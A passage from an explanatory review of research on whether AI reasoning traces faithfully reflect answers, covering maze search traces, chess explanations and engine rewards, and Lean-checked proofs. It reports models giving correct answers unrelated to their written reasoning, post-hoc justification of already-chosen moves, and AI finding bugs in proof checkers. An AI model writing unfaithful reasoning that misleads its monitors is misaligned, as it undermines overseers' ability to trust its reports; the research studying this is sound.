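Here g is the number of steps from the start along the best route found so far, and h estimates the remaining distance. In these mazes, h is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A* repeatedly takes the open cell with the lowest f, moves it to the closed list and adds its free neighbours to the open list. When it closes the goal, it follows the route back to the start. This route is as short as possible because h never overestimates the remaining distance and never falls by more than one per step.

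The trace records each addition to the open list as "create" and each move to the closed list as "close". Suppose the start is at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5). The neighbouring cell (1, 4) is one step from the start and an estimated two from the goal, so the trace contains "create 1 4 c1 c2".

The validator reads these operations in order and updates its own copies of the two lists. It looks for:

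- an operation that it can't parse
- an operation on a wall
- a new cell that isn't next to the one just closed
- an operation on a cell that is already closed
- an attempt to close a cell that isn't on the open list
- a trace that ends without closing the goal
- a final plan that differs from the route found in the trace

The checker reports only the first error, since one mistake can make many later operations invalid. None of these checks requires the trace to close the cell with the lowest f, so a trace can pass without exploring the maze in A*'s order. The researchers also accepted any legal route to the goal, not just the shortest.

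### Correct plans after invalid traces

Valmeekam and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on 30 × 30 mazes. They started from a 0.5-billion-parameter design and cut its vocabulary to 944 tokens, which left about 380 million parameters. They trained one set of models on 500,000 mazes without loops and another on 500,000 mazes with randomly placed walls. In the training data for some models, each maze came with its own A* trace. For others, the researchers swapped traces between mazes, so each maze came with a correct plan but a trace from an unrelated maze.

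They then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final plan. The table gives results on 1,000 new mazes of the type each model had trained on. The validity figures cover only responses with a correct plan.

| Training data | Correct plans | Valid traces | Correct plans after RL | Valid traces after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops, plans only | 10.0% | – | – | – |
| No loops, matching traces | 79.9% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 98.2% |
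| No loops, swapped traces | 83.3% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Random walls, matching traces | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 89.1% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

Valmeekam and colleagues argue that if trace validity reliably predicted correct plans, every correct plan would follow a valid trace. This standard is strict because a trace can run to thousands of tokens, and one bad operation in a dead end makes it invalid even if it doesn't affect the final plan. By a looser standard, 97.7% is a close match.

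Correct plans followed valid traces less often on harder mazes. The researchers trained another model on mazes whose A* traces had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, 87.9% of its correct plans followed valid traces. On mazes needing 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it found a correct plan only 16.2% of the time, and 51.8% of those plans followed valid traces. Some of this decline is to be expected, since a longer trace has more chances for error.

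Cases where the trace and the plan disagree are more informative. In 8.2% of its responses across five types of maze, the model trained on loop-free mazes wrote a trace that followed the rules all the way to the goal, then gave a plan with a different route. It can't have simply copied those plans from its traces.

The models trained on swapped traces learned to write traces for mazes other than the one they were given. The first error in a trace was usually closing a cell that wasn't on the open list, often because the trace started from the wrong place. These models still generally found correct plans at least as often as the models trained on matching traces. On cave-like mazes unlike those in training, the swapped-trace model trained on mazes with random walls found a correct plan 95.4% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the matching-trace model. A second training run and a different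 shuffling of the traces gave similar results.

It isn't clear why irrelevant text helps so much. As the researchers swapped a larger share of the traces, accuracy first fell and then recovered, which they think suggests that consistency matters more than correctness. Writing more tokens may also let a model do more computation before it answers, even if the text is irrelevant.

The swapped-trace result comes from different models, so it doesn't show that models trained on matching traces ignore them. A direct test would be to alter a matching trace partway through so that it leads to the goal by another route, then check whether the plan follows the new route.

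Reinforcement learning did not reliably improve the traces. Their validity rose slightly in the model trained on loop-free mazes but fell by nearly half in the one trained on random walls, even though that model's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%.

The length of a trace was also not a good guide to the difficulty of a maze. For the model trained on loop-free mazes, the rank correlation between the lengths of its traces and A*'s was 0.98 on mazes of that type but 0.02 on mazes with random walls. On 100 open grids with no maze, the model found the goal in five and often wrote until it reached its 32,000-token limit.

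### Do the maze results apply to large pretrained models?

Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 loop-free mazes. They rewrote the A* traces as English sentences in a fixed format, so a validator could still check them.

| Correct plans | Plans only | Matching traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free mazes, as in training | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
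| Mazes with long corridors | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Cave-like mazes | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |
| Random walls | 0.2% | 6.0% | 0.7% |

Valmeekam and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with those from the small models, because training on swapped traces still greatly improved on the original Qwen model, which solved about 1% of the loop-free mazes. But the fairer comparison is with training on plans alone, and relative to that, the swapped traces barely helped and sometimes hurt. Matching traces helped a great deal on mazes with long corridors, where every correct plan followed a valid trace. The most surprising finding from the small models therefore did not carry over. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have learned to solve mazes before they trained it.

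Pretrained models can also learn to write valid searches when the task requires them. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training*, Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models with 1 to 3 billion parameters to prove statements from a list of facts and rules. The proof was the answer, and the models got credit only if all of it was correct. They learned first from A* traces in which each step gave the facts and the rule it used, and then from rewards based on the same algorithm. On one dataset, the 3-billion-parameter model went from almost no correct proofs to 93.5% in its best result. The much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, which had examples in its prompt but no such training, reached 79.6%.

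The maze experiments show that a trace can improve accuracy even when its content is irrelevant, so better answers are not evidence of a meaningful trace. Finding out whether a given large model relies on what it writes takes a separate test. Until there is evidence that a model does, Valmeekam and colleagues advise against depending on traces to monitor safety-critical systems, and recommend having an outside system verify the answers instead. That is good advice for mazes, but it doesn't help when nobody can verify the answer.

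### Can a reader work out the move from the explanation?

Free-form explanations have no fixed set of operations to replay. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, tested them indirectly. GPT-4.1-mini chose and explained moves in 200 chess endgame puzzles. Parfenova removed explicit mentions of moves from the explanations, then gave each explanation and its position to a "decoder", a language model that had to guess the intended move.

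When GPT-4.1-mini was also the decoder, it recovered the move it had chosen from 38–40% of explanations, depending on the prompt style, and the correct move from only 6–9%. The second figure is unsurprising, because GPT-4.1-mini had chosen the correct move only about 8% of the time, and a good explanation of a wrong move shouldn't lead the reader to the right one.

Other decoders recovered the chosen move much less often. Llama-3.3-70B recovered it from about 7–8% of explanations and Qwen3-32B from 6–10%. When GPT-4.1-mini decodes its own explanations, it may simply be choosing the same move again from the position. The other models were less likely to share its preferences, but they may also have been worse at chess.

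Parfenova ran further controls with these two decoders on 50 of the puzzles:

| Chosen move recovered from | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Position and masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and another puzzle's explanation | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Position and unmasked explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

The gains from adding the masked explanations to the position were too small to distinguish from chance. These figures may understate what the explanations contain, because the decoders often returned no usable move, which counted as a failure. On the other hand, the masking left in some clues, such as words about pawn promotion, which an audit found in 56.7% of sampled explanations.

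Chess vocabulary also made explanations look better than they were. In rook endings, explanations that mentioned an expected theme, such as rook activity, let the decoder recover the chosen move 52% of the time, compared with 40% for the others. But the chosen moves were correct less often (9.2% compared with 14.3%).

Recoverability is only a proxy for faithfulness because it measures whether a reader can infer the move from the text, not whether the reasoning in the text produced the move. A model could choose a move without reasoning it through, then write a clear justification from which a decoder would easily recover the move. A faithful explanation could also fail the test if the decoder plays chess badly or the masking removes a detail the decoder needs.

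Explanations can still affect a model that reads them. Parfenova had Qwen2.5-32B rank every legal move, with and without an explanation written for a different puzzle. With the briefest style of explanation, the correct move ranked in the top three 26% of the time, down from 42% without the explanation. The irrelevant text caused this drop, but in a different model from the one that wrote it.

### Checking chess commentary for false statements

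A checker can also test only whether the statements about a move are true, without considering the reasons for the move. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026) gave language models a chess position and a move, and asked them to explain the move to a club player. Their system, ACT-Eval, uses GPT-5.4 to split the commentary into small claims and check them with more than 15 tools, including Stockfish and programs that list attacked squares.

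For example, a model might claim that moving the queen to e4 centralises it, attacks the bishop on b4 and prepares its entry along the e-file. The queen does reach the centre, but it doesn't attack b4, and a pawn on e5 blocks the file. The system therefore accepts only the first part of the claim.

Across 325 pairs of positions and moves, the share of false parts ranged from 10.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 55.5% for Qwen3-8B when the models wrote without tools. Giving GPT-5.4 access to the tools while it wrote reduced its rate from 22.0% to 9.2%. Its F1 score for identifying bad moves, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 12.5 to 97.6 out of 100. Hebbar and colleagues acknowledge that this increase mostly shows that the model can report an engine's evaluation, not that it judges chess better. The tools did not help GPT-5.4 identify what mattered, since it covered about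 44% of the points human experts had made whether or not it had access to the tools.

A language model that grades commentary without such tools is a poor substitute. Hebbar and colleagues tested an earlier method that gives the grader an engine's analysis but doesn't check individual claims. The grader gave high marks for relevance to 96.9% of the commentaries GPT-5.4 wrote without tools, and to the same share of those in which at least half of the checked parts were false.

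Many of ACT-Eval's tools are exact, but the system can still make mistakes because a language model has to interpret each claim, choose the right tool and read the result. In a test on 29 claims that four chess players had all confidently marked as wrong, ACT-Eval missed 21%, compared with 48% for the same model without tools. When ACT-Eval rejected a claim, the players usually agreed, but they often found errors in claims it had accepted. The true rates of false statements may therefore be higher than reported.

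### Using an engine to train the reasoning

An engine that can check a model's statements can also be used to reward the model for correct ones. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, first trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 10,000 example traces built from Stockfish's analysis. Each trace covers three candidate moves in a fixed format, with statements about captures, checks, the likely continuation and the player's winning chances, and ends with the best move. Because every statement has a predictable place, a simple program can extract it.

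The models then practised on chess puzzles. They received one reward for the strength of the chosen move and others for the accuracy of each statement. For winning chances, a claim within 0.1 percentage points of Stockfish's figure earns the full reward, and one more than 10 points away earns nothing. In between, the reward is

r = 1 − (d − 0.1) / 9.9

where d is the difference in percentage points. If Stockfish gives 87% and the model writes 82%, d is 5 and the reward is about 0.51. A further reward checks that the model plays the candidate to which it gave the highest winning chance. The training puts more weight on whichever kinds of statement the model still gets wrong most often.

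| Model and training | Best move found | Error in winning chances | Captures described correctly | Move matches the trace's highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, example traces only | 21.2% | 31.0 points | 39.9% | 96.1% |
| Qwen, then rewards for moves | 53.4% | 45.2 points | 21.5% | 72.1% |
| Qwen, then rewards for moves and statements | 53.6% | 21.8 points | 61.5% | 97.8% |
| Llama, example traces only | 21.5% | 34.6 points | 46.3% | 97.8% |
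| Llama, then rewards for moves | 54.1% | 73.2 points | 12.0% | 31.2% |
| Llama, then rewards for moves and statements | 54.5% | 28.6 points | 52.3% | 98.5% |

Rewarding only the move more than doubled accuracy but made the traces much worse. In nearly 70% of positions, the Llama model's choice contradicted its own written estimates, so those estimates can't have been the reason for it. Rewarding the statements as well fixed the traces without reducing accuracy. The size of the change in the winning-chance figures is harder to interpret because the researchers counted a missing estimate as an error of 100 points, so a model that stopped writing estimates would score as badly as one whose estimates were wildly wrong.

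Kim and colleagues found much the same in school mathematics problems, where arithmetic can be checked exactly. A small Qwen model rewarded only for correct answers got 76.0% of problems right, but only 65.8% of its written calculations were correct. Rewarding the calculations too raised their accuracy to 90.5%, while answer accuracy was 76.3%.

An engine can also supply the content of the reasoning traces a model trains on. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash a puzzle together with Stockfish's principal variation and hints such as the puzzle's theme. They told Gemini to write as if it had to find the solution itself, without mentioning that it had been given the answer. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 39,000 of these texts.

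This model had solved almost none of the test puzzles before training. Afterwards it found the right first move in 40.9% of them, and further training with rewards for correct moves raised this to 48.1%. Gemini 3 Flash, working without the solutions, scored 40.8%. The pretence seemed to help, since accuracy in a smaller experiment with 8,000 texts was 20.1% with it and 16.3% without it.

These texts are unfaithful by design as accounts of how Gemini reached the answer, since they describe a discovery that never happened. The trained model doesn't receive the solution, so it could still use the same kind of text to find a move. But Tang and colleagues measured whether it found the right move and didn't test whether it did so through the reasoning it wrote. They suggest that the traces may not capture the real logic of the hardest puzzles, where accuracy fell from 26% to 22% during the reward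 stage.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) built reasoning traces from lines of play that a chess language model had generated itself. Rewarding complete solutions then led the model to choose correct moves that it had almost never chosen before on hard puzzles, but also reinforced some wrong moves.

### Does this make the reasoning faithful?

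The accuracy of a model's statements and the faithfulness of its reasoning can change in opposite directions during the same training. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) compared two ways of preparing a 7-billion-parameter model for reinforcement learning on chess tasks. One version trained mainly on naming the best move immediately, and the other mainly on giving the best line of four to six half-moves and the resulting change in the engine's score. Both also trained on small amounts of several other kinds of data.

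| | Best-move training | Best-line training |
|---|---|---|
| Moves mentioned in traces that were legal, before RL | 48% | 48% |
| Moves mentioned in traces that were legal, after RL | 83% | 88% |
| Reasoning score out of 10, before RL | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Reasoning score out of 10, after RL | 2.2 | 5.1 |

Both versions played well and mentioned far fewer illegal moves, although training rewarded only their answers. But the version trained on best moves often ended with a good move that was unrelated to the reasoning above it. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that it had in effect already decided on a move and was trying to justify it. The reasoning score averages a language model's ratings of effectiveness, efficiency and faithfulness, and leaves out factual accuracy. The faithfulness ratings are a rough measure, since they correlated at 0.68 and 0.43 with those of two of the researchers.

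The language model rated whether the answer agreed with the trace. Disagreement is good evidence that a trace is unfaithful, but agreement is weak evidence that it is faithful, and so is the 98% consistency that Kim and colleagues achieved. A model can earn the consistency reward by comparing its estimates and playing the move with the highest one, or by settling on a move first and then writing the highest estimate next to it. The rewards for accurate estimates discourage the second method when the chosen move is bad, but when the move is good, both methods can produce identical traces.

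Two experiments could help show whether a model uses the estimates in its trace to choose a move or writes them to suit a move it has already chosen. Researchers could swap the estimates for two candidate moves in a finished trace and let the model continue. If it switches moves, the estimates affect its choice, though it may still have written the original ones to suit an earlier choice. Researchers could also ask for a move before the model writes anything. If the model nearly always gives the same move with and without a trace, the trace probably adds little to the decision.

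### Can the same engine still be the test?

In the study by Kim and colleagues, Stockfish supplied the example traces, the rewards for evaluations and lines, and the answers for the final test. The test positions were new, and Stockfish searched them to depth 30 instead of 25, so the results show that the models learned something general, but not whether it was about chess or about Stockfish. The winning chances, for instance, come from the Lichess formula, so a model that predicts them well has learned that conversion, which differs from Stockfish's own. A model can also learn the engine's mistakes, and a test against the same engine would count those as correct.

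The additional grading by language models was not independent either, because the graders received a summary of Stockfish's analysis. Kim and colleagues also trained a version of the model with GPT-4o-mini's ratings as the reward, and other graders rated its traces below those of the version trained with engine checks. The model trained on GPT-4o-mini's ratings often wrote as if thinking out loud, which may have looked like careful reasoning to GPT-4o-mini.

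An exact reference loses less of its value as a check when a model is trained against it. The rules of chess determine whether a move is a capture or gives check, so a correct statement remains correct even if the model was rewarded for making it. For evaluations, researchers could compare the model's claims about endgame positions with a tablebase that wasn't used in training, or use Leela as a second opinion on positions with more pieces. They could also leave one type of statement unrewarded, such as which pieces are undefended, and check whether it becomes more accurate anyway. If only the rewarded statements improve, the model has probably learned to produce those statements rather than to understand the position better.

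## Checking mathematical reasoning with proof assistants

In mathematics, a proof assistant can serve as an exact reference that checks whole arguments as well as answers. It is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, and Lean is one of the most widely used. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer does this check because there are usually too many steps for a person.

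### How Lean checks a proof

Here is a complete Lean theorem with its proof:

```
theorem larger (a b c : ℝ) (p : a > b) (q : b > c) : a > c := lt_trans q p
```

The part before `:=` is the formal statement. It introduces three real numbers and two assumptions, p (that a > b) and q (that b > c), and ends with the conclusion, a > c. The part after `:=` is the proof object. It uses `lt_trans`, a theorem from Lean's shared library, Mathlib. Given proofs of x < y and y < z, `lt_trans` produces a proof of x < z.

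Lean treats every statement as a type, much as a programming language has types for numbers and text. A proof of the statement is an object of that type, so Lean checks a proof by working out the object's type and comparing it with the statement. Here q proves c < b and p proves b < a, so `lt_trans q p` proves c < a, which is the same as a > c. The types match, so Lean accepts the theorem. If the statement ended with c > a instead, the same object would have the wrong type and Lean would reject it.

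Because long proof objects are tedious to write, people and AI models usually write tactics, which are commands that break the current goal into simpler ones until none remain. Lean builds the proof object from these tactics. A faulty tactic can't make a false theorem pass, because a small program called the kernel checks the finished object. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes the kernel as the trusted component that the rest of Lean is built around.

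Every proof rests on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, sets out a strict policy that permits only three. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection, and the third lets definitions group related objects together and treat them as equal. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, which shows whether its proof assumes something extra or still contains `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

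If the kernel has no bug, acceptance guarantees that the formal statement follows from its definitions and the listed axioms, but not that the definitions mean what a reader expects. Lwin gives the example of `IsGreatest`, which normally means that an element belongs to a set and that nothing in the set exceeds it. If a proof file redefines the term to require only the first condition, Lean will accept a proof that 1 is the greatest element of {1, 2, 3}, and the theorem will look unchanged.

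The kernel can also contain bugs. According to Breitner, AI models became very good at finding them in 2026, and there was a short spike of discoveries in Lean's kernel and other checkers. The usual defence is to run several independently written checkers on the same proof, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner wrote a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

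In practice, checking what Lean code proves matters more than simply having the code. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for non-specialists, warns that AI-generated Lean code must pass several tests before anyone can rely on it, and that in many cases nobody had yet run them systematically.

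### When Lean checks the wrong thing

Formalisation, the translation of ordinary mathematics into Lean, can go wrong even for a statement as simple as a − b + b = a. The statement is true if a and b are integers or real numbers, but it can be false if they are natural numbers. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, and with a = 2 and b = 3 the left side equals 3 instead of 2. A translator that picks the wrong type can therefore make a correct step look wrong.

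Lean's definition of subtraction on natural numbers can hide a mistake, because it sets a − b to 0 when b is larger than a. The claim that a − b is never negative is false for integers, but Lean would accept a proof of it if a and b were declared as natural numbers.

In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call it a semantic mismatch when the statement Lean checks differs from the one in the informal proof. A translator can cause a mismatch by dropping or adding an assumption, or by reversing an implication.

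They also describe a locality mismatch, which can occur even when the translation is perfect. Suppose a student writes 16/64 = 1/4 and justifies it by cancelling the two 6s. Lean can prove that 16/64 = 1/4, but the student's reasoning is still wrong, because the same cancellation would turn 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2. A strong prover makes this problem worse because it can prove the conclusion without the flawed step. To check the student's reasoning, Lean has to check the cancellation itself.

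### FaithSieve, step by step

FaithSieve uses Lean to find the first wrong step in a proof written in ordinary language. A language model first splits each step into smaller ones, ideally with a single inference in each. The model must not correct anything, since a repaired proof would hide the error. Experts examined 50 of these decompositions and found that 43 preserved the first error.

The model then records the proof state, meaning the available assumptions and the goal still to prove, before and after each inference. If a proof considers odd and even values of m separately, for example, one state leads to two new ones, each with an extra assumption about m. The median olympiad proof has 14 state transitions.

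Checking every transition in Lean would take a lot of computation, so the model rates how suspicious each one looks, from 0 to 1. FaithSieve focuses on the earliest transition rated above 0.6. It also examines up to six transitions before that one, in case the mistake came earlier.

FaithSieve turns each transition selected for checking into one or more obligations, which are explicit claims that have to be true for the transition to be valid. If the proof adds a new fact, the obligation is that the fact follows from what came before. If it splits into cases, the obligation is that the cases cover every possibility. When a transition adds a fact and also changes the goal, FaithSieve creates two obligations, so that the proof can't use the new fact before the system has checked it.

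A language model translates each obligation into Lean and revises it until it compiles. A semantic checker, also a language model, then scores how faithful the translation is:

S = √(P × C) × H

P measures how well the translation preserves the assumptions. To calculate it, the checker rates each original assumption from 0 (missing or contradicted) to 1 (exactly preserved) and takes the average. C measures how well the translation preserves the conclusion. H is the average of five broader ratings, such as whether the mathematical objects and the direction of any implication are still the same. C and H also range from 0 to 1.

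Suppose a translation drops one of two assumptions but keeps the conclusion, and H is 0.9. Then P is 0.5, C is 1 and S is √0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.64. Because the formula multiplies the scores, a completely wrong conclusion makes S zero however well the translation preserves the assumptions. Some errors, such as stating the converse, lead to rejection whatever the value of S. After a rejection, the model gets a report of what changed and tries again.

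Obligations that pass go to a prover, which has ten minutes for each, except that a simpler program handles pure arithmetic. The prover tries to prove the obligation if the transition looked sound, or its negation if the transition looked wrong. If it finds no proof, the result counts as inconclusive, because the prover may not be good enough. FaithSieve then reports the earliest step with reliable evidence against it. If there is none, a language model weighs all the results and decides.

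In one example, a solution derived 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14, then concluded that a = 4/3. FaithSieve produced a Lean proof that this is false. The paper's explanation incorrectly gives the value as 4/5. Adding twice the second equation to the first gives 30a = 48, so a = 8/5. The Lean theorem is still correct because it states only that a is not 4/3, but for the same reason it doesn't check the explanation printed beneath it.

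### How much Lean helped

Wang and colleagues tested FaithSieve on proofs written by GPT-4o for 350 olympiad problems and 200 university-level ones. Mathematics PhD students had marked the first error in each proof or labelled the proof correct, though such labels can be wrong. With GPT-5.4 as its language model, FaithSieve gave exactly the right verdict on 81.43% of the olympiad proofs, compared with 72.29% when GPT-5.4 judged them directly. On the university-level proofs, the figures were 84.5% and 75.0%.

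The researchers also removed or weakened parts of the system and repeated the olympiad test:

| Version | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Full system | 81.43% |
| Proof states only, without local review or Lean | 75.71% |
| Local review of transitions, without Lean | 73.43% |
| Direct judging | 72.29% |
| Full system with the faithfulness filter loosened or off | 70.86% |
| Full system without local transitions | 60.86% |

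With a weak filter, the system did slightly worse than direct judging, which doesn't use Lean. Proofs of the wrong statements were apparently misleading enough to cancel out the benefit of the other proofs. Removing the local transitions hurt performance even more, as expected from the locality mismatch.

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Direct judging wrongly found an error in 33 of the 153 correct olympiad proofs, and FaithSieve did so in 14. Each method accepted 8 of the 197 incorrect proofs. FaithSieve was also somewhat better at locating the error in incorrect proofs that both methods rejected.

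Two experts reviewed 135 translations and found that the faithfulness filter had accepted 105 of the 115 faithful ones but also 13 of the 20 unfaithful ones. Some of those 13 had extra assumptions, and others were trivially true. Lean's guarantee is exact, but it applies to the original proof only if the translation is faithful, and the language model that judges this makes mistakes.

FaithSieve also used 137 times as many tokens per problem as direct judging. The extra tokens alone probably don't explain the gain. In a separate test of 200 problems with a smaller model, FaithSieve gave the right verdict on 61.0%, compared with 55.5% for the best method that used a broadly similar number of tokens without Lean.

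### Translators that correct mistakes

In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) measured semantic mismatch without needing people to write correct translations. They took 12,784 reasoning steps from solutions that human experts had marked as error-free and had GPT-5.2 alter each one slightly to make it wrong. Other checks suggested that about 98% of the alterations worked. Eight translators converted both versions of every step into Lean, and a prover tried to prove each translation or its negation.

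Two clear signs of an unfaithful translation are error induction, where a correct step becomes a statement that Lean can refute, and silent correction, where a wrong step becomes one that Lean can prove.

In one example, a problem assumed that 3ˣ = 5, and one step was altered by changing 45 to 51. A translator called Kimina treated x as a real number in the original step but as a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the altered statement had an impossible assumption. Anything can be proved from an impossible assumption, so the wrong conclusion became provable.

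All four translators specially trained for this task often silently corrected wrong steps. Goedel, the best of them at translating correct steps, was also the most likely to do this. Four general-purpose models did it much less often. Cornish and colleagues think the likely cause is that specialised translators learn from provable statements, so they learn to produce provable ones. That may help when proving theorems, but it removes the errors that someone checking a model's reasoning wants to find.

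They combine the failures into a lower bound:

unfaithful translations ≥ ½ × error induction + ½ × silent correction + failed translations

Error induction is measured as a share of the correct steps and silent correction as a share of the altered steps, so each rate gets half the weight. The failures include both correct and altered steps. The true rate of mistranslation may be much higher, because the prover misses some cases and the test can't detect changes in meaning that leave a true statement true or a false statement false. For example, a translator that turned every correct step into 0 = 0 and every wrong step into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

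One way to reduce silent correction is to prevent the translator from adjusting the problem to suit the solution. In *VeryTrace*, Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026) point out that if a solution breaks one of the problem's constraints, a translator may leave that constraint out. In their system, which uses its own formal language instead of Lean, one model extracts the facts and constraints before seeing any of the reasoning, and another then translates the reasoning. The system also separates mechanical checks, such as arithmetic, from steps that only a language model can judge.

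### When a failed check is not a mathematical error

A correct step can fail a check because the translation is poor or the prover can't find a proof. FaithSieve treats such failures as inconclusive, but a system that has to give a verdict may report an error that isn't there.

*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) tested a proof-checking system in an undergraduate linear algebra course. Students wrote proofs in ordinary language, and the system translated them into Lean, checked each step and explained the result. Of 56 proofs that experts judged fully correct, it marked 11 as containing an error and another 4 as incomplete.

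Some correct steps failed because a student used an unusual strategy that the system's library of helper theorems didn't cover. Others failed because the student left out something a human reader would assume. For example, if a student wrote P = UΣV without saying that these were matrices, LeanSide might treat them as ordinary numbers.

The system rarely accepted incorrect proofs, but it translated 22 of 117 wrong steps unfaithfully, compared with 18 of 1,038 correct ones. In 12 cases the student had made a small slip, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, so that the dimensions no longer matched. Lean can't compile a product of mismatched matrices even as a false statement, so the translator kept revising the code until it compiled, which corrected the student's mistake.

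In *MAGENTA*, Leang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to separate mathematical errors from coding errors. One model solves a problem, a second translates the problem and the proposed answer into Lean, and a third tries to prove the result. When a proof fails, another model uses Lean's error message to diagnose the cause. If the mathematics is wrong, the solver starts again with the feedback. If only the Lean code is wrong, the prover repairs it and the answer stays the same. In one problem, the solver had derived π⁷ instead of π⁶, an error that repairing the code could not have fixed.

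With each of four solvers, MAGENTA eventually produced verified answers to all 93 problems from three recent competitions. It also solved all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, using a solver with only 7 billion parameters. When the researchers replaced the feedback with independent attempts, the system solved only one of the six. This shows that feedback from Lean helps, but not how much separating the error types contributes, because the independent attempts also lacked Lean's error messages.

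A second experiment shows how much the results depend on translating the problem correctly. MAGENTA normally uses a language model as a judge to reject formal statements that don't match the original problem. In a test on 30 problems, the system verified 19 answers with the judge, all of them correct. Without the judge, it verified 11, and 5 of those were wrong. In those five cases, Lean had correctly checked a proof of a statement that didn't match the problem.

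Leang and colleagues found gaps between the formal proof and the explanation in words, even when the answer and the proof were both right. They added another language model to look for such gaps, which made the explanations more complete. A proof that Lean accepts therefore isn't evidence that the accompanying explanation is valid, let alone that it describes how the model found the answer.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

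The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that there was a four-page note but no paper. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code.

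The danger of a semantic mismatch was unusually small. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, from a project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so neither Alpöge nor Claude had to decide how to state it. Experts had vetted that statement, and two independent tools confirmed that the new theorem matched it exactly. There was also no risk of a locality mismatch, because Lean checked the proof itself and not an informal argument that might differ from it.

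The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers, including con-leche, had accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

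The result is therefore certain, but the check does not show how Claude found it. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Lean accepts both versions. A proof checker accepts any valid proof, so the finished proof need not resemble the search that led to it and could leave out failed attempts, guesses and the reasons for choosing one approach over another.

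The check also does not give readers an understanding of the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) outlines the argument in three stages. The first, which contains almost all the difficulty, uses results from number theory to prove an upper bound on certain sums over prime numbers. The second uses analysis to show that any zero to the right of the critical line would violate the bound. The third uses a symmetry of the zeta function to rule out zeros to the left.

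Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof with help from several AI models. The draft of 22 November runs to 265 pages and reduces the bound to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms, but it does not prove any of them outright. Although Lean had already accepted a complete proof, a specialist with AI assistance had not written a complete account of it for human readers. The Lean and Mathlib communities hope that other mathematicians will help explain the proof's new ideas.

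Two months before the proof appeared, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that solving major problems is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. They accepted that AI can now solve such problems, but said that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous ones as a benchmark.

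Hales puts more weight on the consistency of mathematics and its reliability as a support for science and civilisation. A verified proof provides that reliability even if nobody understands it, so anyone who needs the Riemann hypothesis for another theorem can now use it. But someone deciding whether to trust Claude's next argument learns much less from the proof, especially if that argument concerns something nobody can state in Lean.

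Formalising more mathematics would extend what Lean can check, but in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn against doing it as fast as possible. They support a large, coordinated effort and expect it to help mathematical discovery if it is done well. They think a poorly run effort is more likely to cause lasting damage than simply to be wasted.

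## What agreement means once the model is better than its reference

Outside formal mathematics, most references are fallible. This matters little while a model is much weaker than its reference, because nearly every disagreement is the model's mistake. As the model improves, a growing share of the disagreements are the reference's mistakes, and a score that counts every disagreement against the model becomes misleading.

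### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose a model and a reference answer the same yes-or-no questions. The model is right with probability m, the reference is right with probability r, and they make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right, which has probability mr. They also agree when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − m)(1 − r), because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. So:

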